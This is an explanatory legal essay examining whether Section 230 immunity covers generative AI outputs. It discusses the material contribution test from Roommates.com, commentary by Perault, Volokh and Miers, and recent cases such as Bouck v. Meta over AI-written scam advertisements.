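# Why Section 230 Immunity May Not Protect Generative AI Outputs

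## What Section 230 says and why AI outputs seem to fall outside it

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (47 U.S.C. § 230), a 1996 federal law, shields websites, apps and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lawyers usually call this protection an immunity, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that it is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid being sued.

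Section 230 predates generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that compose text or images in answer to a user's request (the prompt). When such a system produces something defamatory or otherwise unlawful, the company behind it may want the protection that a social network has for its users' posts. Many lawyers and the two members of Congress who drafted the law think the company doesn't qualify, because the law covers other people's words and they don't think a chatbot's output counts as that.

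### A user's post, and the case that led to the law

Suppose a diner falsely writes on a restaurant-review site that a named chef was convicted of fraud. The chef can sue the diner for defamation. Without Section 230, the chef might also sue the site, since publishers as well as writers can be liable for defamation. Section 230(c)(1) blocks this second suit. Under it, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives many users access to a computer server, which includes nearly every website, app and search engine. The information content provider here is the diner.

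Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law, and a 2018 amendment added one for some sex-trafficking claims. The statute therefore doesn't protect against a copyright suit over an AI output, regardless of who counts as the author.

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a New York libel case, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). Chief Judge Alex Kozinski recounted the case's history in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Prodigy, an early online service with message boards, deleted some messages for offensiveness or "bad taste". The New York court reasoned that this made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore responsible for a libelous message it had not deleted. Its rival CompuServe had escaped liability in a similar case because it had no chance to review material before it was posted. The ruling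 therefore left a service that removed some offensive messages worse off than one that reviewed none. Prodigy, which received over 60,000 postings a day, said it would stop deleting messages if the alternative was being responsible for all of them.

The 1996 conference report on the Act named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision that the new section would overrule. Kozinski concluded that Congress meant to immunise "the removal of user-generated content, not the creation of content". This history helps the case against immunity for AI outputs, because people who sue over something a chatbot made up are not complaining that the company failed to moderate what its users wrote. But the statute's stated policies extend beyond moderation. They include promoting the development of "interactive media" and keeping the market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and an AI company can fairly cite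 both.

### Three questions, one of them hard

Courts usually turn the sentence in (c)(1) into a test with three parts, which Matt Perault set out in *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT* (2023), an essay for the legal site Lawfare:

1. Does the defendant run or use an interactive computer service?
2. Would the claim make the defendant answer for the content as its publisher or speaker?
3. Does the claim rest on content from another information content provider?

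A single "no" defeats the defence.

A chatbot almost certainly meets the first part, because the company runs the model on servers that many people reach over the internet. A defamation case meets the second, because the plaintiff is suing the company for publishing a falsehood. Other claims, such as one that a product's design was dangerous, may not meet it. For the third part, suppose a customer asks a chatbot about the chef, and the chatbot, rather than a diner, composes the false sentence about fraud. Section 230 applies only if someone other than the company is the provider of that sentence. The candidates are the customer who typed the question and the many people whose writing went into the model's training data.

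Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" provided over the internet. Because of the words "in part", one piece of information can have several providers, and a company that is one of them cannot say the information came only from "another". In *Roommates.com*, the website argued that its users were the authors because they took the last step before publication. Kozinski answered that a cinema projectionist who pushes the last button before a film appears is not the film's sole producer.

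So an AI company gains little by showing that others contributed to an output. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, conceded in *Sorry Sydney* that the training-data authors, the company and perhaps the user might at most be called co-creators. But a co-creator is responsible "in part" for the output, which is enough to make it an information content provider under (f)(3).

What the definition leaves open is how much a company must do, and to what. The statute does not define "creation" or "development".

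### *Roommates.com* and the material contribution test

The leading case is *Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided en banc, with more than the usual three judges. The website matched people with spare rooms to people looking for a room. Before users could search or post, the site required them to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to state their preferences for a housemate on the same three points. Subscribers chose many of these answers from drop-down menus. Two fair-housing groups sued under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The trial court held that Section 230 barred the federal claims and dismissed them.

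The appeals court considered each part of the site separately. It gave no immunity for the questions, because the site had written them. The answers were harder to decide because subscribers had picked them, but the site had required an answer and supplied a short list of permitted ones. The majority held that this made the site a developer of the resulting profiles. The site also had no immunity for search and email tools that hid listings based on those answers. It did keep its immunity for an open box headed "Additional Comments", where some subscribers wrote openly racist demands, because the company published these as written and had done nothing to solicit them.

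To reach that result, the majority had to define "development". In its broadest sense, the word would cover an ordinary search engine, which would leave nothing of the immunity. If it covered only material that originates entirely with the website, as the majority took the dissent to suggest, the words "in part" would add nothing. Kozinski chose a meaning in between, under which a service develops content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", not by merely adding to it. This is the material contribution test, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that a number of other courts have adopted it.

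In Kozinski's examples, a website operator who corrects a user's spelling or trims a post for length keeps the immunity. An operator who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit makes the message libellous. A search engine that returns results for "white roommate" keeps it, because it has only provided what the opinion calls neutral tools.

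A language model can make an error much like the deleted "not." For example, it might work from an accurate news report of an acquittal and write that the defendant was convicted. The model would then have introduced the falsehood, which is the unlawful element. The case against immunity looks even stronger when a model makes up an accusation (usually called a hallucination) that appears nowhere in its training data. The Congressional Research Service thought a court could treat such a claim as new information that the provider had created.

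It also saw a problem for companies whose systems only assemble existing facts into something new. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a federal appeals court denied immunity to a website that sold other people's telephone records. Although the site had not written the records, it had paid researchers to obtain them, knowing they were confidential, and the disclosure was the legal harm. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, by contrast, Google kept its immunity although its search page ran snippets together in a way that seemed to link the plaintiff to a child-indecency case. The court did not think Google's software had contributed materially to any defamation by removing spaces and changing fonts.

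Still, *Roommates.com* gives AI companies some support. The majority said that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, so that websites do not suffer "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from clever lawsuits. Three of the eleven judges would have gone further and protected the website's profiles and search functions too. A company can also argue that a language model is a neutral tool because it runs the same process whatever the user types.

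The test is also an odd fit for AI, because the court built it to decide when a service becomes responsible for words that a user supplied. If software composed the words, a judge may find that the company *created* them, without having to decide what "development" means. The Congressional Research Service noted this possibility, which would make the neutral-tools argument irrelevant.

A company that loses Section 230 immunity can still win the case, because the plaintiff must prove defamation or whatever else the claim may be.

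### Perault's argument

Perault was directing a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina when the essay appeared on 22 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and later became head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The legal part of the essay is short. Written out as premises, with one step that Perault leaves unstated, it runs like this:

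1. Section 230 protects a service only against claims about information from another information content provider.
2. Whoever is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information is a content provider of it.
3. A large language model that drafts text on request, or writes up a summary of search results, develops that text at least in part.
4. The company that deploys the model is responsible for what the model develops. (This is the unstated step.)
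5. So the company cannot use Section 230 against claims that arise from the text.

Perault contrasts generative AI with older services. Twitter does not draft its users' tweets, and most Google results only point to websites that already exist.

Step 4 has to be stated because the statute refers to a "person or entity", and software is presumably neither. Perault moves from ChatGPT being a content provider to OpenAI, Microsoft and Google being liable without discussing that step. The step seems safe because the companies build, tune and run the systems, but it is less simple when one firm develops a model and another puts it in a product.

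Opponents will challenge step 3. Perault supports it with the passage in *Roommates.com* about pre-populated answers, but does not address the opinion's later test of whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Drafting a text does not always meet that test. If a user tells a chatbot to write a limerick accusing a named neighbour of theft, the chatbot only puts the user's accusation into verse. Perault's argument is strongest when the system itself supplied the harmful content. Jess Miers, writing at Techdirt, rejected the conclusion more broadly, arguing that courts already protect search snippets that software generates from other people's material.

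Whether Section 230 covers a language model depends on the facts, and Perault did not claim that every use falls outside it. The same model might be a content provider in one product and not in another. If a search engine used it only to rank results or highlight passages of a page, a court might well keep the immunity in place. The essay sees both benefits and drawbacks in the loss of immunity, and much of it is about reform. It loosely describes language models as content providers "rather than" interactive computer services, but as Kozinski had pointed out, a company can be both at once, immune for some of what it shows and potentially liable for the rest.

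### What Justice Gorsuch said

The day before Perault's essay appeared, the Supreme Court heard argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris terrorist attacks had sued Google because YouTube recommended Islamic State videos. The Ninth Circuit had found most of the suit barred by Section 230, reasoning that an algorithm that treats all content alike is a neutral tool. During the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch brought up AI, and people have quoted the remark ever since, often as if it were a ruling. The Washington Examiner's headline was *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*.

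Gorsuch's remarks are more tentative in the U.S. Supreme Court's official transcript. He began with § 230(f)(4), which defines an "access software provider", one kind of interactive computer service, by listing things its software does, including to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Gorsuch asked the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, to assume that these activities are normally protected and that a company becomes a content provider under (f)(3) only by doing something beyond them. He then turned to what he understood to be Schnapper's objection to the neutral tools rule, that AI can generate content even when it follows neutral rules. "Artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," Gorsuch said. That would be content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" and "that is not protected."

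He then said "let's assume that's right, okay?" because he wanted to know what would follow for YouTube's recommendations. One option he offered was to send the case back because the Ninth Circuit had overlooked the possibility that neutral tools can generate content. Schnapper replied that this was not the family's theory. The remark was therefore one justice's premise in a hypothetical about video recommendations. He named no product, and a judge's comments at oral argument are not binding on any court.

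It still helps show how the text might sort AI products. It is hard to describe a chatbot writing a poem as picking or choosing anything. Summarising a web page fits the text more easily, because "digest" is an ordinary word for summarising, and (f)(4) also lists software that can "reorganize, or translate" content. The importance of the list is disputed, however. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, taking up Gorsuch's questions, objected that under the family's position, the same activities that make a website an interactive computer service would also deprive it of the law's protection. Schnapper answered that (f)(4) defines only access software providers, that YouTube is not one, and that the provision made sense in 1996, when CompuServe and Prodigy gave their customers software on diskettes.

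Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted the three-part test. In Tech Policy Press's *Transcript Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*, Jackson says "I don't see three elements" and reads the law as a defense against claims that a platform failed to block or remove what others posted. That reading would be unlikely to protect AI outputs, though Jackson was not discussing AI.

In May 2023, the Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment in *Gonzalez* and sent the case back without deciding what Section 230 covers. On the same day, it held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that very similar allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting terrorism. That ruling left little in the *Gonzalez* complaint "independent of §230", a phrase Fisher quotes in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

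### The two authors of the law

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, and Christopher Cox, a former Republican congressman from California, wrote Section 230. In a 2023 opinion piece for Fortune, they argued that it does not protect generative AI, because the law does not protect anyone who creates or develops content "even in part", and applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content".

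Cox had gone into more detail that May, in Marketplace's interview *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023). The interviewer raised an incident in which ChatGPT had accused a real law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a Washington Post article, inventing both the accusation and the citation. Cox said Section 230 "clearly would not protect that". He also added the step missing from Perault's argument: "People in the end are going to be responsible, not algorithms."

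Sen. Ron Wyden and former Rep. Cox do not want the law read narrowly across the board. In a January 2023 brief in *Gonzalez*, they had argued that Section 230 covers targeted recommendations as fully as other ways of presenting users' content, according to a release from Wyden's office, *Sen. Wyden and former Rep. Cox Urge Supreme Court To Uphold Precedent* (2023). They would protect a company that arranges what its users wrote, even by algorithm, but not one whose software writes the content itself.

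Cox states the rule more strictly than the courts do. He told The Washington Post that a service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content at issue", a remark Above the Law reprinted in *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Under *Roommates.com*, a service may contribute a lot to the content, as long as it does not contribute materially to what makes the content unlawful.

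Courts also do not defer to a statute's drafters on what it means. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court said that legislative history made after enactment is not a legitimate tool of interpretation. When Congress voted in 1996, it had the text and the conference report, and could not have relied on what two of its members would say 27 years later. A judge may find Wyden and Cox's reading of the words "in part" persuasive on its merits, but the fact that they wrote those words adds almost nothing to the reading's legal weight.

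## How system design affects the answer, and the case for immunity

To use Section 230, an AI provider has to show that someone else provided the unlawful content. How easily it can do so depends partly on how its system produces an answer. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined the main designs in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* They think courts would be wrong to grant immunity to all generative AI or to refuse it to all.

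### From predicted text to quotation

A base model is a language model trained to predict the next word across a huge collection of text and not refined much further. If a user asks it what someone was accused of, it will generally produce an accusation rather than decline to answer, because that is the kind of text that usually follows such a question. ChatGPT is more refined, but in 2023 one version still falsely stated that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets, probably because he has written academic articles about trade secrets.

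Henderson and colleagues think base models will often fall outside Section 230, because the text they generate is new. They allow for some exceptions, such as when a model reproduces a memorised passage word for word, because that output is more like a search result. Models are especially likely to memorise passages that appear many times in the training data.

An extractive system only quotes existing text. Google's featured snippets, for example, find a passage on a web page and highlight the part that answers the user's question. More elaborate versions build an answer from quotations from several pages. This design has a better chance of immunity because it resembles the search features that courts have already protected.

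Exact quotations can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues found a Google result that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but without its heading the list meant the opposite. They think a court might refuse immunity here because the change in meaning, much like the deleted "not" in Kozinski's example, would be the cause of any harm.

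Retrieval-augmented generation falls between these designs. The software searches for relevant pages and adds their text to the prompt, and a language model writes an answer based on them. If the answer is a fair paraphrase, the provider can compare it to a search snippet. But the model may also add claims that none of the pages contain. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. Those systems are long out of date, but any error that still gets through raises the same legal problem. A citation may even make a false accusation more harmful, since readers will think a reputable source made it.

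Sometimes the company that runs a model didn't build it. In 2023, for example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had a chat service that offered only other developers' models. Henderson and colleagues suggest in a footnote that such a host probably has immunity, even if the developer does not. This is plausible because the developer supplied the software, but it isn't obvious, because the host's servers generated the text and the developer may never have seen it. The host's case for immunity seems weaker if it has retrained the model or written standing instructions for it.

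A model that runs entirely on the user's own computer may not be an interactive computer service, because the statute requires such a service to give multiple users access to a server. Henderson and colleagues think a developer could easily get around this requirement, for example by having the model check the time online.

### One question and four possible answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What crimes has Ann Cole been accused of?" Cole used to be a school treasurer, and the police have never charged her with anything.

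(a) A blog post falsely says that police charged Cole with theft, and the chatbot quotes that sentence with a link. The blogger created the accusation, so the AI provider should be immune, and Cole can sue the blogger.

(b) The chatbot reads the same post and writes, "According to a local blog, police have charged Ann Cole with theft." The system produced this wording, but everything defamatory in it came from the blogger, so the provider probably keeps its immunity under the material contribution test. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues against immunity for chatbots' libels in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, but accepts in a footnote that accurate summaries may still have it. The summary has to be accurate because, if the blog had said only that some parents suspected Cole, the system would have added the police charge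 itself.

(c) One news article says that Cole stepped down as school treasurer in May. Another, about a different school, says that police arrested "the former treasurer" in June. The chatbot prints the two quotations together, and the user concludes that police arrested Cole, which neither journalist wrote. Henderson and colleagues would give the provider immunity for the quotations but not for the false context in which its system placed them. The provider could reasonably answer that publishers have always selected and arranged material and that courts usually protect those choices. The outcome of this version is probably the hardest to predict.

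(d) Nobody has published an accusation against Cole, but the chatbot answers that police charged her with embezzlement in 2019. The user's question assumed an accusation existed but did not contain one. The crime, the charge and the date came from the provider's system, so on the ordinary reading of the statute the provider is responsible for creating them.

The design of a system limits which of these answers it can give. A system that only quotes cannot invent the embezzlement charge, though it can join the two articles misleadingly. A retrieval-augmented system can give any of the four answers, so a court would have to compare the particular answer with the retrieved pages rather than decide from the type of product. A base model has no retrieved pages, and it may be hard to establish whether an accusation came from the training data or was made up.

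### Miers's argument and the search cases

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known case for immunity in a March 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. Miers argues that everything in an output comes from third parties, because ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types a prompt and builds its reply from patterns in text that other people wrote. On this view, ChatGPT is an algorithm processing third-party content, which courts have protected for years. Miers compares ChatGPT to the "Additional Comments" box in *Roommates.com*, since it is open to any request and OpenAI does not encourage unlawful ones.

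The policy argument for immunity is that developers cannot foresee every prompt, and that without immunity someone could bait a chatbot into an unlawful response and then sue over it. Miers accepts that a company that hard-coded unlawful answers would probably lose its immunity, and that Section 230 may not stop claims about dangerous product design.

Replying to a reader below the Techdirt article, Miers said that the point about remixing other people's content "isn't the strongest". Miers thought the strongest argument was that the user who writes the prompt is the creator, but was unsure what would happen if an AI acted without human prompting.

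Three cases about older software give this argument some support. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, Sutton (2016) ruled for Google over a search preview that seemed to link Colin O'Kroley to a child-indecency case. A digest of Texas court opinions had listed O'Kroley's case directly after that one, and the preview showed part of each entry with an ellipsis between them. This looks much like example (c).

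However, O'Kroley had argued that the ellipsis made Google responsible for the false link, and Sutton replied that Google had not added the ellipsis, which was already in the digest's own preview. The case therefore protects a company that copies a misleading juxtaposition, but doesn't settle whether a company is protected when its own software creates one. Miers and Henderson and colleagues both report that the court acknowledged that the snippets could be a separate creation of content, but the opinion contains no such passage. Sutton wrote that Google was "merely providing access to, and reproducing" the text.

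In *Obado v. Magedson*, a New Jersey case, Pisano (2014) dismissed claims against Google, Yahoo and other companies over search results that led to hostile blog posts. Dennis Obado also complained that suggested search terms, such as "Dennis Obado and criminal", were defamatory. Pisano held that immunity covers automatically suggested terms because they show only that other websites and users have connected a person's name with those words. In *Dennis Obado v. Ed Magedson*, a federal appeals court agreed that the companies were immune. Pisano's reasoning helps an AI provider whose model repeats an existing rumour, but it helps much less when nobody had made the connection before, as with Cole's embezzlement charge.

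The third case comes closest to protecting something that software made. A locksmith whose business had a one-star review argued that Yelp had authored the star rating because it designed the rating system. McKeown (2016), in *Kimzey v. Yelp!*, disagreed. Yelp's overall rating for a business combines many users' scores into one figure, and McKeown still regarded it as "user-generated data". That figure may be one that no user entered, so the case shows that a service can transform what users provide without becoming its creator.

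A language model, though, can turn harmless sources into a damaging claim, while Yelp could not have produced a one-star average from five-star reviews. McKeown also wrote that the immunity does not extend to content that a service itself creates or develops. But the opinion helps defendants on procedure, because a plaintiff who accuses a service of fabricating users' content must allege facts that make this plausible. If a chatbot cites sources that don't contain its accusation, the plaintiff has such a fact to allege.

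Some academics have also argued for immunity. Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023) concluded that Section 230 would protect the creators and hosts of services like ChatGPT in many cases. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) surveyed more recent work, including two articles that support this reading. The lawyer Louis Shaheen argues that the text of the law covers generative AI because outputs stem from users' prompts. Shaheen dislikes this result and would protect only companies that take steps to prevent harm. Veronica Arias, of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the platform is not the speaker because all the content comes from third parties. Arias would prefer that policymakers, rather than courts, work out how the law applies.

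### Why rearranging other people's words may not be enough

Volokh's main reply is that everyone writes with words that other people have used before, and learns how to arrange them by reading. If Volokh copied each word of a defamatory post from a different web page, the post would still be new, and Volokh would have no immunity for it. By contrast, Section 230 can protect someone who pastes another person's complete statement into a blog. Immunity therefore depends on whether a third party had already made the statement, not on where the individual words came from.

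Public Knowledge similarly argues that someone who watches conspiracy videos and then repeats their false claims in a new video can't avoid liability by saying "I learned it on YouTube!" This goes a little further than Volokh's argument, because the claims themselves were not new. Public Knowledge thinks a service can have immunity without quoting its sources in full or word for word, but only if it is publishing someone else's content and not just using information taken from it. On that view, example (b) is less safe for the AI provider than the material contribution test suggests, particularly if the chatbot doesn't mention the blog and states the accusation as fact.

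The Volokh Conspiracy article also answers Miers's use of *Roommates.com*. Miers quoted Kozinski's assurance that websites will be immune if they neither encourage illegal content nor require users to enter it. Volokh points out that Kozinski was referring to websites that republish what users enter, not websites that write something illegal themselves.

The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank that favours immunity, concedes that humans also remix other people's words without complete protection. It appeals instead to the "spirit" of Section 230 and to the scale of the digital world. Scale is a serious policy concern, as it was for Prodigy, but the text of the law requires another information content provider, and scale doesn't help to identify one.

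Immunity also affects whom the injured person could sue. When a website is immune for a user's post, the user remains liable, at least in theory. Volokh notes that if an AI provider were immune for an accusation its system invented, the victim would have no claim against anyone. Reason magazine has raised the possibility that the chatbot might itself be the separate content provider, but that would leave the same gap, since nobody can collect damages from a chatbot. The Regulatory Review reports that the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones think lawyers who attribute an output to the tool, the user or the developer are also choosing between social values, and should make that choice openly. The gap in liability is one reason to attribute the output to the developer when the model invented the harmful statement.

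### AI search summaries

The two sides are closest on search engines that write their own summaries. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when AI pulls out quotations, snippets or sources as a search engine does. Google's AI Overviews go further and place a generated answer above the ordinary results. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* warns that AI search companies may face more liability than earlier search engines. The word "digest" in the statute, which Gorsuch raised, helps these companies somewhat, but a system digests a page only if what it writes is actually based on that page.

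A pending Minnesota case depends on that distinction. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. In *Defamation by chatbot*, defamation lawyer Baughman (2026) reports that, according to the company, this statement appeared nowhere else on the internet, including in the sources Google cited. Baughman argues that the remixing defence should fail if a plaintiff can prove this. In *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, Ryan (2024) expects courts to deny immunity where an AI system materially contributes to content. Neither argument would defeat immunity for a summary that faithfully repeated a false news report.

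### When the user supplies the accusation

The argument for immunity is strongest when the user has already made up the libel, as with the limerick about a neighbour. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "Write a post saying that Ann Cole stole $5,000 from the school," and then publishes the result. If the post only restates the prompt in better prose, the user supplied the whole accusation. Henderson and colleagues think a model that reuses information from a prompt behaves more like a platform copying its users' words. Immunity also wouldn't leave Cole without a remedy, because she can sue the user.

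A court that followed *Roommates.com* closely would probably ask only who made the post defamatory, which would be the user. But the provider could still lose if the court treated composing the sentences as "creation", a possibility the Congressional Research Service noted. Similarly, a website that paid staff to write accusations at users' request would struggle to describe the results as third-party content.

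The provider has a weaker claim to immunity if the system embellishes. Suppose the post adds, without the user having said so, that two teachers saw Cole take the money. The provider might be immune for the allegation of theft but not for the invented witnesses. Henderson and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for "factual support" for the argument that a man named Brian Lee committed a robbery on a particular night. They find it unclear whether the system is making a factual assertion or helping with a story. They were discussing liability for defamation, but the division is fairly clear for Section 230, since the user supplied the conclusion and the system supplied the false evidence. If the user had asked for a fictional story about a robber called Brian Lee, the provider shouldn't need immunity, because the user would know that the answer was not a factual claim.

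A provider that argues the harmful content came from the user's prompt has a harder case with images than with text. The Regulatory Review describes the worldwide scrutiny of Grok, xAI's chatbot, after it generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A user might supply an ordinary photograph and ask for an explicit version. The user chose the victim and had the idea, but the harmful material is the explicit image, which did not exist until the system made it. A written accusation, by contrast, can be complete in the prompt.

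## What courts have decided about harmful AI outputs

Few American judges have decided whether Section 230 covers text written by AI, and the clearest ruling concerns an advertising tool rather than a chatbot. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, on 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for northern California refused to dismiss a suit over fraudulent advertisements that Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped to write. Other suits over AI outputs have centered on defamation law, product liability or the First Amendment, often because the company didn't ask for a ruling on Section 230.

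### The scam advertisements in *Bouck*

The plaintiffs lost money in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and sell their own holdings before the price collapses. The scheme involved China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram promised large returns and led people to WhatsApp groups, where the scammers persuaded them to buy. Many of the advertisements used the likeness of Savita Subramanian, a prominent market analyst at Bank of America. According to the complaint, at least 86 variations featured her.

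The plaintiffs claim that Meta contributed to the fraud through three of its tools for advertisers, described in extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Flexible Format picks the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will do best. Dynamic Creative combines an advertiser's pictures, text and video in new ways for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative goes further by using generative AI to write new versions of the text and alter the images. It can also add a button, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

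Meta argued that these were neutral tools and that the scammers had supplied everything objectionable. Seeborg pointed to an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Advantage+ Creative to make an advertisement asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". Some of the results repeated that line, but others contained promises the journalist had not written, including one of steady weekly income from "our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without inspiration from the scammers, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta."

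This is the material contribution test applied to generated text. The advertisements were unlawful because they contained false statements, and the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Meta's software wrote some of them. The reasoning also fits the two witnesses the system invented in the Ann Cole example.

Seeborg was ruling on a motion to dismiss, however, so he had to assume that the allegations were true. The Reuters experiment showed what the tool could do, but Meta might still have proved that the tool added nothing false to the advertisements these plaintiffs saw. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Goldman suggests one broad reading of the decision, under which Section 230 covers material that a model copies word for word but not anything new that it writes. Other judges can disagree, because one trial court's decision does not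 bind another.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue that a generative tool deserves immunity because its output depends on what the user enters and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This argument is reasonable for a tool that only polishes an advertiser's claims. But if treating all users alike were enough to make a tool neutral, a chatbot that invented a criminal charge in answer to an innocent question would be neutral too.

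Seeborg relied partly on *Forrest v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a case from the same court in which scammers had impersonated a well-known businessman to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. The judge in *Forrest* found a factual dispute over Meta's role because the plaintiff alleged that Meta's tools determined how the finished advertisements looked. Seeborg thought the *Bouck* allegations were stronger because they included AI-written text. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes the two decisions as part of an emerging trend, though so far the trend consists only of rulings by the same court on Meta's advertising tools.

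### Amplifying an advertisement is different from writing it

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, another suit over advertisements for a Chinese stock scheme. These plaintiffs were financial advisers whose likenesses the scammers had used. They argued that Meta had helped develop the advertisements by using its algorithms to show them to more people.

Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". The scammers alone had decided to impersonate the advisers and invent their endorsements, and Meta's targeting tools were content-neutral. In *Bouck*, by contrast, Meta was allegedly "a genuine co-conspirator in the creation of the offending content". Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* also contrasts the two rulings. The difference gives future plaintiffs a reason to look for a generative tool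 involved in creating the content. The advisers have since amended their complaint, and The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta moved to dismiss the new version on 21 May.

Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old as the company's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a suit alleging that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise a mass murderer. Neither company had written the content in question, so even the Fourth Circuit's view offers limited help to a company whose model generated the harmful content.

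### Why the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway

On 11 June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which blocks most class actions under state law over false statements in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped to create the false statements. Meta pointed out that, if so, they were suing over Meta's own false statements about a stock, and the 1998 Act blocked their suit.

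The plaintiffs replied that Meta's misrepresentations had drawn them into the investment groups but were not material to their decision to buy the shares. Seeborg reasoned that the Act barred the claims if the statements mattered to the purchase, and that the claims failed on their merits if they didn't. Another judge on the court followed this reasoning in July and held that the Act also barred two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*. Goldman notes that the *Bouck* plaintiffs could in theory sue under federal securities law, but doubts that they will, because such claims are hard to plead and it would be difficult or impossible to hold Meta liable.

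The 1998 Act doesn't affect a libel suit or a claim over a death. A plaintiff who avoids Section 230 by arguing that the company is the author still has to prove the rest of the case, including fault. In March, Judge Seeborg let the claim for aiding and abetting fraud proceed, although that claim requires actual knowledge. He thought a jury could infer knowledge because the advertisements had passed Meta's review and were "facially ridiculous". Meta objected that its review was largely automated, and Seeborg answered that Meta could not plead ignorance by giving the job to software.

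Goldman criticises this part of the ruling for giving too little attention to the question of when a machine "knows" something. The question is likely to come up again with chatbots, because normally no employee reads an answer before the user does.

### Which AI companies have used Section 230

Meta relied on Section 230 in both March cases, but companies sued over what their chatbots wrote have been more cautious about invoking it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but chose to defend the case under ordinary defamation law. This was probably sensible, because a ruling that ChatGPT's output was OpenAI's own content could have hurt the company in many later cases. Google made a similar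 choice in *Starbuck v. Google*, where it based its motion to dismiss on damages, publication and fault.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. The judge probably did not rule on a Section 230 defence, although Brown (2026), in *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, reports that the judge rejected one. In the order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida describes the defendants as arguing "primarily" that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app was not a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* states that the court did not address Section 230, and Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* goes through the ruling claim by claim without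 mentioning it.

OpenAI has not entirely given up the Section 230 defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide are suing over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to press reports, OpenAI's November 2025 answer listed Section 230 among its defences. Listing a defence is a smaller step than asking a judge to dismiss the case on that ground. Defendants usually list every defence they might want in an answer, because they can lose any they leave out.

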